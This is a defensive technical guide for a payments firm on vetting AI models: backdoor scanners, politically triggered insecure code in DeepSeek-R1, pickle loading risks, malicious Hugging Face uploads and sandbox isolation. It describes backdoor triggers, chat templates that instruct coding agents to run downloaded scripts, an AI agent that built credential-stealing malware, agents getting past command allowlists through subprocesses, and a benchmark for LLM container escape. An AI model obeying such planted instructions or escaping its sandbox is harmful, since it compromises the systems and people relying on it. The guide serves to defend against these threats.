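1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and records what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
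2. It looks for fragments that recur in these texts.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the prompt, whether the output becomes less varied, and whether it departs sharply from the normal answer.
4. It ranks the fragments. An approximate match is often enough, because backdoors tolerate variation. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time.

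The table below shows the results from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed malicious output, so a clean result lowers the probability of such a backdoor about eightfold, for example from 1 in 100 to 1 in 800. It raised no alarm on 13 clean models, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 20%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the method works best on fixed outputs and warns against treating it as a "silver bullet". The payments firm worries mostly about triggers for insecure code, for which the evidence comes from six models.

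The scanner also depends on the model leaking its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Of 512 freely generated texts, only one was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated it. The test used plain sampling, not Microsoft's full procedure, but it suggests that triggers based on themes are much harder to detect than triggers based on specific strings.

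Khilar's method looks for backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from the suspect's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token, and compares the result with a few ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same base. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate was "ledger". The method failed completely once the attacker trained against it, which did not weaken the backdoor. The models tested were tiny, and Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis degrades badly on large ones.

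A customer without the weights can still test a model by sending prompts. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called CodeScan. It relies on the observation that a poisoned model tends to complete its insecure code once it has produced the first token, even without the trigger. CodeScan takes 20 harmless beginnings of programs, appends each token of a vocabulary in turn, and lets the model continue. If programs with the same structure keep appearing, a language model checks that structure for a flaw named in advance. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires a million short generations for each kind of flaw.

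CodeScan compares the structure of code because poisoned code can vary in its names and values. BAIT, an earlier scanner that looks for identical wording, recovered the insecure code in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when given the right first token. The tests covered three flaws, including switched-off certificate checks, which would let an impostor pose as the firm's bank. The researchers made all 117 models by fine-tuning open ones, 90 on poisoned data and 27 on clean data. A commercial agent may not let its customer choose how an answer begins.

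*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compared two cruder searches on six models. One feeds each answer back as the next prompt, and the other repeats the same prompt.

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, as reported in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) | Model files | 36 of 41 with a fixed output; most, but not all, of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
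| Khilar | Model files, trusted base model, a few clean variants | 14 of 14 ordinary ones; 0 of 16 and 0 of 8 against two attackers who knew the method | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Yan and colleagues | Prompts, list of flaws | Average F1 score of about 0.98 on 117 models, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms | Counted in the F1 score |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, feeding answers back | Prompts | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 of 1,185 clean rounds |
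| The same study, repeating one prompt | Prompts | A trigger in 0.83% of rounds | 0 of 1,200 clean rounds |

Neither of the last two methods found anything on one of the six models.

An organisation that holds the weights can also check a model during use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work in which simple classifiers used a backdoored model's internal activity to detect that it was about to misbehave. Without information about the trigger, they ranked a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The researchers had built those backdoors themselves, so the figure may not hold for an attacker's. The fraud team's classifier may be easier to scan than either language model, because older trigger searches can work on models with few possible outputs, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note.

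### Sensitive words and insecure code

A model can write worse code when its prompt contains certain words, even if nobody planted a trigger. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security vendor CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights so that filters in DeepSeek's own service couldn't affect the result.

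The testers wrote 50 coding tasks and varied only the instruction that tells the model whom it is working for, for example a financial institution based in Tibet. They ran each task five times with each of 121 wordings of that instruction, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A language model then scored the security of the code. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when checked against a person's scores for 85 answers.

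R1 wrote vulnerable programs 19% of the time when the instruction had no added words, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. For a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote payment code with passwords written into it and claimed to follow PayPal's best practices. It refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

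CrowdStrike describes the rise in the share of vulnerable programs from 19% to 27.2% as almost 50%. Each wording had 250 answers, so the rise is about 20 more vulnerable programs, and the worst of 121 wordings will look somewhat worse than it is. However, CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. Random errors by the scoring model would shrink such a gap, but a scoring model that reacted to the same sensitive words could create one. An independent repetition with human reviewers would settle whether the gap is real.

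CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggests that training for political conformity may have taught the model to associate politically sensitive words with bad things in general. If so, a developer can produce the effect of a backdoor by accident, and a search for malicious training examples would find none.

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding model in the environment where they'll use it. The payments firm could run its own tasks with and without the merchant names, countries and customer groups that appear in its prompts. To detect a difference between 19% and 27% four times out of five, it would need roughly 400 answers for each wording.

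### Country of origin and licence

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models. NIST reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was weaker than leading American models at cyber and software engineering tasks, though it improved on earlier open-weight models. The model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

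CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and rated it about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed. Digital Today reports that the evaluation used nine benchmarks in five areas and rated the model as level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

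These findings concern capability and censorship, so the payments firm can't use them to determine whether either model has a backdoor. Capability is relevant to ordinary mistakes, though, because CrowdStrike found that newer models wrote vulnerable code less often on average. Given the language result, the firm should test a model in the languages its analysts type.

A model's country of origin can explain a defect and be a reason to look for one. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which may explain R1's behaviour. But political slant is not confined to one country. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the CrowdStrike result alongside the American model Grok. Origin matters most when the developer also runs the service, because the developer's home country then has some control over the data. Running the same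 weights on a firm's own isolated servers removes that problem, but any defects in the weights remain.

The licence sets out what the firm may do with the files but does not affect how the model behaves. A developer can release a model under an open licence without publishing the training data, which an inspector would need to look for poisoned documents.

### Two common rules

The provider of a closed-weight model has staff who look for faults, and it can correct a fault for all its customers at once, so there is some truth in the claim that closed models are safer because someone is accountable. But accountability starts after the damage, and the payments firm would have to show what the model did. If the provider has since replaced the version, the firm can't repeat the event, and without its own copy of the prompts and answers it may have no case. In any event, the firm's customers will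 complain to the firm, because its system lost their money.

Open-weight models can be inspected in ways that closed-weight models cannot. CrowdStrike could test R1 without the service's filters, and Microsoft's scanner needs the model files to work. But somebody has to do the inspecting, and CrowdStrike published its results ten months after R1's weights became public. Attackers can also study the files for as long as they like. Inspection does not make a model better at resisting prompt injection either. On Gray Swan's tracker, an open model from Nvidia did far worse than a closed one from Google.

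For the payments firm, the choice depends more on what each tool does. The analysts' tool handles transaction records, which is a strong reason to keep the model on the firm's own machines. The coding agent mostly needs source code and benefits from a more capable model, so a closed-weight service is defensible if customer data stays out of the project folder.

### Admission checklist

| Check | Closed-weight model behind the coding agent | Open-weight model behind the analysts' tool |
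|---|---|---|
| Identity | Record the provider and exact version name; ask how long the provider will keep serving it | Record the publisher and the hash of every file |
| Data | Agree retention, training use, staff access and location in the contract; remove customer records and passwords from project folders | Confirm from network logs that the server sends nothing out; limit who may read its logs |
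| Changes | Run the fixed test tasks weekly | Compare hashes at every start; repeat the tests after fine-tuning or a new template |
| Faults | Keep prompts and answers; name the provider's contact and the contract clause | Keep prompts and answers; name an employee who can withdraw the model; keep the previous version ready |
| Behaviour | Test the firm's own tasks and wording; ask which backdoor tests the provider ran and what they found | Test the firm's own tasks and wording; run a backdoor scan on the files |
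| Highest trust level for its output before review | 3, scoped access | 3 if the publisher and files check out, otherwise 2, closed sandbox |

A model that passes the checklist can be used, but its output still starts at the lowest trust level. Both models should then have equally strong sandboxes, least privilege, and the same review before anything reaches live payments. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) shows why they also need network limits. A backdoored agent can send out data from its session through the tools it is allowed to use, and blocking the connection stops this even if nobody has found the trigger. Unlike the analysts' tool, the coding agent needs a connection to its provider, which the firm should give to the agent program but not to the code the agent runs.

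## Accepting and loading model files

The payments firm's fraud classifier is still at the display-only level. Changing the file format would not remove a backdoor from its weights, but the format largely determines whether loading the file can also run untrusted code.

### Pickle and safetensors

Python programs commonly save objects with pickle, a module that comes with the language. Pickle can store almost any Python object, including a complete model, by writing a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When a program loads the file, Python carries out these instructions in order. Most of them create data such as numbers, text or lists, but a few import a function by name and call it.

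A harmless pickle file could contain this list:

1. Import the function `print`, which displays text.
2. Put the text "Hello from the file" on the stack.
3. Call the function with that text.
4. Stop, and return whatever is on top of the stack.

Loading this file displays a greeting, although the user only wanted to read some data. The format lets the first instruction name any function, so an attacker can name one that runs system commands with all the rights of the person who loaded the file.

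Benign models also need function calls. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library whose saved models call the library's own function for reading weights from disk. A loader that refused every call would fail on such models.

Hugging Face, which runs the largest public model hub, released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes its layout as a short prefix, a plain-text header, and then the raw numbers. The header lists each block of numbers with its name, type, shape and position. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, and no part of the file can name a function to call. Other formats fall between these two in safety.

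| Format | What the file contains | What can happen on loading |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including many PyTorch files | Instructions and numbers | Any Python function can run |
| Older Keras files (HDF5) | The model's design, numbers, sometimes Python code for a layer | The layer's code can run |
| TensorFlow SavedModel, ONNX | A fixed plan of calculations, and numbers | An attacker could abuse some permitted operations, but Kellas and colleagues know of no real attack |
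| GGUF, common for language models on personal computers | Settings, a chat template and numbers | No known way to run code by design, but the template affects every prompt |
| Safetensors | A header and numbers | No known way to run code by design |

### Code and instructions outside the weights

A file that contains only weights doesn't describe how to combine them. The loading program must already have the model's design, as *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. When a design is new, its developer often publishes Python code alongside the weights. If the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting, Hugging Face's libraries download that code and run it with all of the user's permissions.

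*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of the 2.1 million repositories (model folders) on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. The share was 4.65% on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, and 100% on PyTorch Hub, which has only 26 repositories. The Hugging Face share is low, but 64.4% of the models with such code there generate text, like the one behind the analysts' tool, and one of them is DeepSeek-R1.

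Model files can also contain code. Neural networks calculate in steps called layers, and older Keras files could store a custom layer, known as a Lambda layer, as Python code. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) identifies Lambda layers as a source of vulnerabilities and notes that TensorFlow's SavedModel format doesn't support them.

A chat template, usually a short script in a language called Jinja, can contain instructions to the model. *BadTemplate* (2026) reports that anyone who controls the script can add text to the system prompt, which governs the model's general behaviour, without the user noticing. The result resembles a backdoor but needs none of the training that Souly and colleagues used to plant theirs. In a GGUF file, the template is a text field next to the weights. Programs load it automatically, and an attacker can change it with an ordinary file editor, as *Inference-Time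 Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains. Safetensors models keep their chat settings in a separate file, which is just as easy to change, according to 黃's article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* on the Hong Kong news site HK01.

Tokenizer settings include a table that maps each token's number to a piece of text. If someone alters an entry, the model reads or writes different words even though the hash of the weights stays the same. Some tokenizers also come with Python files, which run under the same `trust_remote_code` setting.

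The loading program can also have flaws. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) reports three in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image, video and audio models. Diffusers checked for custom code after one download, then made a second download for the files it would use, so code that the check hadn't seen could run even with `trust_remote_code` off. The maintainers fixed all three flaws in version 0.38.0, in May 2026. For users who couldn't update at once, they recommended loading only from audited local copies.

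### Recent malicious uploads

On 29 and 30 November 2026, attackers created most of a network of fake pages on Hugging Face, which included 3,501 hosted demos and at least 201 model repositories. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes how the pages led visitors to install password-stealing software by hand. Some of the model repositories were empty, so a file scanner would have found nothing wrong with them.

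On 26 November somebody changed the chat templates of two GGUF language models that people had been downloading for some time. Every reply then began with a command that would unpack and start a Windows remote-control program, which the uploader had hidden in the model file. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes how a scan of all 3,273,389 public repositories on Hugging Face found both models. The scan also found three models whose templates contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script.

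Users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November and 2,807 times by the 29th, by which time Hugging Face had removed them all, 黃 reports. "Victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong, because a download harmed nobody unless a person or an agent then ran the command. For the payments firm, the timing of a download matters more than the total. Anyone who downloaded the first two models before 26 November got the hidden program but not the command that started it, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). A firm that had kept its early copy would have avoided the change, but one that fetched the latest version at every start would have loaded the new template.

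A new account published a fake version of a small Llama model containing credential-stealing code that ran through `trust_remote_code`. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security firm JFrog traced the upload to an AI agent, which had infected its own machine 14 seconds after publishing. A second model from the same account contained no weights and drew no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog saw no sign of real victims.

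Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used Python's pickle format, and that the effects included stolen credentials and remote control of the victim's machine. Estimates of how common malicious models are vary widely. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one search that found 91 among about 760,000 models and another that found 14 among 12,793. The searches used different detectors, which probably explains more of the gap than any change on the hub does.

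### Pickle files on hubs and PyTorch's safer default

Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file in March 2025. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that downloads of repositories with pickle files had risen from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month over two years. The 2.1 billion figure overstates the exposure, because many of these repositories also offer a safetensors version that users may have loaded instead. Repositories that offered models only in pickle format still accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month.

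*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The two surveys suggest that publishers of new models choose pickle less often, but they don't measure a fall, since the first included years of older models. Large language models now mostly come as safetensors or GGUF, but people who fine-tune and republish them sometimes add a pickle file of training settings.

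PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, introduced a weights-only loader for pickle files and made it the default in version 2.6. The loader allows a file to use only functions on a short approved list and raises an error for anything else. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that wasn't on the list.

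The safer default has several gaps:

- It applies to PyTorch's own loading function. Scikit-learn, a library often used for fraud scoring, traditionally saves models with pickle or a relative of it, and loading those files doesn't involve PyTorch's list.
- Other libraries can switch it off. Flair, a language-processing library, does so because its models need functions that the list excludes. NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit did the same, as Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, report.
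- Users can switch it off too, and the instructions for some harmless models tell them to.
- It doesn't restrict repository code or chat templates.

NVIDIA fixed one unsafe loading route in NeMo that Liu and colleagues had reported, but postponed work on another for a year because a fix would have made the application unusable.

### How well scanners and safer loaders work

A scanner examines a file before anyone loads it. Most scanners find the functions that a pickle file names and check them against a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. A safer loader, such as PyTorch's, applies its list while the file loads. PickleBall, a safer loader built by Kellas and colleagues, works out a separate list for each machine-learning library from that library's source code.

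Kellas and colleagues tested on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Pradhan and colleagues inserted malicious code into copies of 1,000 real models in three ways, making 3,000 malicious files, and added 3,000 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless models. Each table cell gives the share of malicious files the tool missed, then the share of harmless files it flagged or refused to load.

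| Tool | Kellas and colleagues | Pradhan and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 10.7%; 6.3% | 100%; 0% | 8.4%; 4.9% |
| PickleScan (scanner) | not tested | 100%; 0% | 0%; 28.7% |
| Fickling (scanner) | not tested | 0%; 94.5% | 1.2%; 99.5% |
| ModelTracer (runs the file and watches it) | 47.6%; 0% | 10.6%; 0% | not tested |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | 0%; 37.7% | 32.0%; 1.8% | not tested |
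| PickleBall (loader) | 0%; 20.2% | not tested | not tested |

The scanner ModelScan missed about a tenth of the malicious files in two tests and all of them in the third. The first two tests consisted mostly of malware that researchers had already found on hubs, whereas Pradhan and colleagues designed the files in the third to get past scanners. A scanner's detection rate therefore applies to known attacks, and the same scanner may miss every file that an attacker has tested against it first.

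The false-alarm figures also depend on which harmless models the researchers chose. Pradhan and colleagues used popular models that Hugging Face's own scanners hadn't flagged. This probably explains why PickleScan raised no false alarms in their test but flagged more than a quarter of the harmless files in Qin and colleagues' test. ModelScan's error rates in the last column cover only the 79% of files it could scan.

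Frequent false alarms make a scanner's warnings hard to use. Suppose one file in 900 is malicious, roughly the rate in the smaller of the two searches that Pradhan and colleagues cite. If PickleScan flags 28.7% of harmless files, it raises about 260 false alarms for every malicious file. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found all of them harmless.

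Liu and colleagues tested four scanners, including two that Hugging Face uses. Of 22 routes by which common libraries load pickle data, all four scanners missed 19 entirely. The team also built files around 133 functions that can do harm during loading, and the best scanner missed 89% of them. Protect AI has since updated its online service, which did best, so these rates describe the scanners as they were in 2025.

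*ShadowPickle* reports average evasion rates of 63%, 42% and 41% for its three kinds of attack across five tools. It also claims in its summary that the attacks evade ten scanners and four hubs. This overstates its results, because Fickling flagged all 3,000 malicious files. Two of the four hubs had no model scanner to evade, and a third hub's scanner didn't examine the uploads. PyTorch's loader stopped every attack of two kinds, but only 39 of the 1,000 attacks of the third kind. The third kind works only if the victim has already installed a package from the attacker, so staff should not install packages just because a model's page recommends them.

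How many harmless models a safer loader can open depends mainly on the library they come from. In Kellas and colleagues' test, PyTorch's loader opened every harmless model from 12 libraries and none from the other four, or 62.3% overall. Most of the refusals came from YOLOv11, an image-recognition library that contributed 51 of the 252 models. PickleBall opened 79.8% overall, including 17 of the 18 Flair models, but only 15 of the 51 from YOLOv11. It also blocked every malicious model, though most of those were known examples. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it.

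DITTO, Qin and colleagues' own scanner, records what a file would do, without running it, and a language model then judges whether that behaviour is normal for a model file. DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. With a small OpenAI model as the judge, it missed 24 malicious files. The language model also reads text from the untrusted file, so an attacker could try prompt injection. When Qin and colleagues tried this, DITTO still identified the attack, but they describe the tests as preliminary.

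### Taking the classifier through intake

Suppose the classifier's repository contains a pickle file of PyTorch weights, a settings file, a Python file defining one custom layer, and a page with instructions to install an extra package. The fraud team member who downloaded it hasn't loaded it. If she had, the firm would need to treat her laptop as compromised and change the passwords stored on it.

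The firm should first look for a safer format. Many repositories offer safetensors and pickle versions side by side, and then the firm can download only the safetensors one. This repository doesn't, so the firm should consider a different classifier or training its own. The fraud team wants to keep this one, which means converting it. (For a scikit-learn model, Hugging Face's Skops format would be a more natural target than safetensors.)

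Next the firm pins the model to an exact revision. On Hugging Face every change to a repository has its own identifier, while a name such as "main" refers to the latest version. The firm downloads the files once by the chosen revision's identifier, hashes each one, and carries out every later step on this local copy. This closes the gap between checking files and using them, which caused the Diffusers flaws. A pinned revision doesn't include the publisher's later fixes, so somebody has to look for updates and take each one through intake as a new file.

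The third step is to check for a signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a model's folder and signs a list of the hashes, so a single signature covers the weights, tokenizer and template. Publishers can sign with their own key or through Sigstore, a public service that ties a signature to an online identity. A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. Checking it can expose an upload from a hijacked account, a threat that Siddiq and colleagues describe, unless the attacker also controls the signing identity. A signature doesn't protect against a dishonest publisher, who can sign malware too. Signing is voluntary, and the classifier is unsigned, so the firm records its publisher as unknown.

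Then the firm scans the pickle file, and the scanner flags `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Qin and colleagues found that ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged a harmless YOLO model for the same function, although an attack could use it too. The alarm therefore doesn't show whether the file is malicious, and a clean result wouldn't have justified letting it out of a sandbox either. A scanner for model files can also miss a malicious Python file beside the weights. Siddiq and colleagues tried four such scanners on repositories with custom code, and none reported anything in the code that runs on loading. General code checkers did report weaknesses in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of the findings concerned one minor programming habit. At the payments firm, a developer reads the twenty-line file with the custom layer and rewrites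 it in the firm's own code.

The firm converts the weights in a closed sandbox. It first tries PyTorch's weights-only loader, which rejects the file because of `getattr`. The firm then loads the file without restrictions in the same sandbox, assuming that any code in it may run. A short script saves the weights as safetensors, and the firm keeps only the new file and deletes the sandbox. Hostile code could have tampered with that file, so the firm checks in a fresh sandbox that the tensors' names and shapes match the model's design. It also compares the new version's scores with the original's on some old transactions. Matching scores show only that the conversion worked. Under the minimum rule, the converted file keeps the trust level of its source.

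The converted file goes into an internal model registry, the firm's own store of approved model files. Its entry for the classifier records the source address, the revision, the hashes before and after conversion, the missing signature, the scanner's alarm and the person who approved the file. The firm's servers load models only from the registry. If researchers later report the publisher as malicious, the firm can look up which machines use the classifier and withdraw it from all of them. An automatic mirror of a public hub is not a substitute for the registry, because it would have copied the altered chat templates on 26 November.

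The analysts' language model needs a shorter version of the same process. It comes as safetensors from a known publisher, so nothing needs converting. Somebody should still read its chat template, which takes a few minutes, and compare it with the one in the original developer's repository. This check matters most when a third party has repackaged the model, as in the GGUF cases. Any later change to the template or tokenizer goes through the registry as a new version.

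When a server loads the classifier, it takes the safetensors file from the registry, checks the hash and builds the model with the firm's own copy of the custom layer. `trust_remote_code` stays off, and the server has no route to the public hub. The firm also keeps the loading libraries up to date, because the Diffusers flaws could let outside code run even with that setting off. The classifier then runs at the closed-sandbox level.

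## Choosing an isolation method for running generated code

The payments firm now has several items that may run only in a closed sandbox: the analysts' generated Python, a coding session that has read a stranger's bug report, and the converted fraud classifier. But "sandbox" can mean anything from a few rules attached to a program to a whole computer simulated in software. The most important difference is how much the code inside shares with the host, because a flaw in any shared part may let the code escape.

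The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over the network. It does this with requests called system calls, of which Linux has several hundred kinds. The kernel controls the whole machine, so code that exploits a bug in it can usually take over everything else.

### Why the agent program can't control what it starts

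Many coding agents check each command against a list before running it. If the firm's list blocks `curl`, a common program for transferring files, the agent can still write a Python test that opens the same connection and then run the project's tests, which the list allows. The agent program checks only the approved command, but the connection comes from a subprocess, a program started by another program. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the agent program cannot monitor or control what a subprocess does, and that attackers often use this kind of indirect route to get past lists of approved commands.

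Inspecting commands more cleverly has the same weakness as filtering generated code. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that can examine each command before it runs but uses the result only to tighten other restrictions.

The kernel can restrict a process and everything it starts, directly or indirectly. But this protects the host only from processes that start inside the sandbox. NVIDIA notes that many products sandbox shell commands but leave out other parts, such as file editing, search and the start-up scripts of local tools. Some products also allow exceptions. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions. Anthropic acknowledges that an injected prompt or a tired user's click can therefore get a command run without them. Before buying a coding agent, the firm should ask the vendor which processes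 run outside the sandbox and who can grant an exception.

### The methods, from language runtimes to full virtual machines

**Language-level isolation** happens within a single process, where an interpreter or engine runs the code without giving it any function for reaching the host's files. An isolate, for example, is a separate area of memory inside one running JavaScript engine. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that runs in a small virtual machine, where a program can use only its own memory and the functions the host program gives it. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) considers WebAssembly particularly suitable for untrusted code.

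A WebAssembly sandbox relies on one barrier, the interpreter, which runs inside the host process. If the interpreter has a memory bug, hostile code can take over that process and all its rights. The analysts' Python also needs pandas, a library for working with tables, and somebody has to rebuild its compiled code for WebAssembly.

**Operating-system sandboxes** use restrictions built into the host's kernel. macOS has Seatbelt, while Linux has Landlock, which limits the folders and network ports a process can use, and seccomp, which blocks chosen system calls. Neither the process nor anything it starts can lift these restrictions afterwards. Bubblewrap, a Linux program, can hide parts of the machine, such as the user's home folder, from a program it runs. These tools suit developers' laptops because they need no separate copy of the operating system and usually no administrator rights.

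Sandboxes that rely on kernel-enforced rules fail when the kernel has an exploitable bug or a rule allows too much. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs from what Sandlock defends against. They also say that its memory limit, which counts the memory a program requests, is weaker against a deliberate attack than the kernel's accounting.

**Containers** package a program with its libraries and give it its own view of files, processes and the network. They share the host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape (Podala Narasimha, 2026, *Containing the Autonomous Operator*). Isolation also fails through configuration mistakes, such as running a container in "privileged" mode or giving it access to the interface that controls Docker, the most common container software. A container is therefore not automatically stronger than an operating-system sandbox. On a Mac, Docker runs its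 containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so an escaping program first reaches the virtual machine and any folders the Mac shares with it.

**A user-space kernel** sits between the container and the host's kernel. The best-known example, Google's gVisor, intercepts the program's system calls and handles most of them itself, so the program reaches far less of the host's kernel. To break out, an attacker normally needs a flaw in gVisor and then another in the part of the host that remains exposed. Some programs may not work properly because they depend on details of Linux that gVisor doesn't reproduce exactly. Wang and Zheng mention build tools in particular.

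**Small virtual machines**, or microVMs, each have their own kernel. A program called a hypervisor creates and runs them, and the processor keeps their memory separate from the host's. Firecracker, from Amazon, starts quickly because it simulates few devices. Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines, so a company can keep its existing container tools. Code that exploits a bug in a microVM's kernel takes over only that microVM. To get out, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the processor, or access to something the host has shared with the microVM.

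**Full virtual machines** separate the kernels as microVMs do, but run a complete operating system with more simulated devices. They support more software but are probably no safer than microVMs, because each simulated device adds code that may contain a bug.

### Start-up time and overhead

The start-up times in the table come from Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock and so have an interest in the comparison. The gVisor overhead comes from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes an agent deployment in healthcare. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) is the source for WebAssembly.

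| Method | What it shares with the host | Approximate start-up | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly | The host process | Shorter than a container's | Limited tools; less predictable speed |
| Sandlock (Landlock and seccomp) | The kernel | 6 ms | No measurable slowdown on a database test |
| Bubblewrap, firejail | The kernel | 30 ms | No control over which websites a program contacts |
| Docker without administrator rights | The kernel | 300 ms | Somebody has to maintain images |
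| gVisor | A reduced part of the kernel | 200 ms | 2–5 ms per new connection; 20–40% on reading files in sequence |
| Firecracker | The hypervisor and hardware | 100 ms | Needs hardware virtualisation |
| Kata | The hypervisor and hardware | Not in the comparison | Needs hardware virtualisation |
| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor and hardware | Not in the comparison | Boots a complete operating system |

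Firecracker starts faster than Docker here, so stronger isolation doesn't have to mean a longer wait. Whether a delay of a few hundred milliseconds matters depends on how often it occurs. The healthcare team measured 500 to 3,000 ms for each answer from its models, which makes gVisor's delays hard to notice, though its agents did little work with files. A coding agent that compiles a large project reads thousands of files, so slower reads would delay it much more. Wang and Zheng object that an agent may run dozens of commands a minute, and that a person waiting would notice hundreds of milliseconds each time. That is a good argument against starting a virtual machine for every command, but an agent can start one at the beginning of a task and run all its commands there.

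Loading the software that the code needs often takes far longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sandbox took 17.4 seconds to be ready when it had to download a container image with pandas and two other Python packages over a fast connection. Downloading and unpacking the packages took 15.0 of those seconds. When the packages were already on disk, importing one of them still took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds, or 2.7 to 7.3 if Python had to compile it first.

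The remedy is a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory from just after it has loaded its packages. Restoring one took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. A single snapshot of every package would be slow too, because the time grows with its size. Sivaraman and colleagues estimate the total as:

time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × (snapshot size in megabytes) + import time of any missing packages

A 100-megabyte snapshot would take about 0.6 seconds, and a 1,000-megabyte snapshot would take about 3.4 seconds. Their system therefore keeps several small snapshots and picks the one with the lowest estimated total time for each program. They measured containers, so the times would be different for a virtual machine.

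It is hard to preload a snapshot with the packages a coding agent will need. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first step, because it chose each step only after seeing the result of the last. The payments firm's analysts, however, ask similar questions every day, so one snapshot with pandas and a charting library would cover most of their programs. The closed sandbox has no network, so a program that needs any other package will fail until somebody adds it to the snapshot.

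### Can a language model break out of a container?

The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well language models can escape from containers. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. Each of its 18 tasks is a container with one known weakness planted in or around it. Four weaknesses concern Kubernetes (the common software for managing many containers), eight concern the container's settings or the software that runs it, and six concern the kernel.

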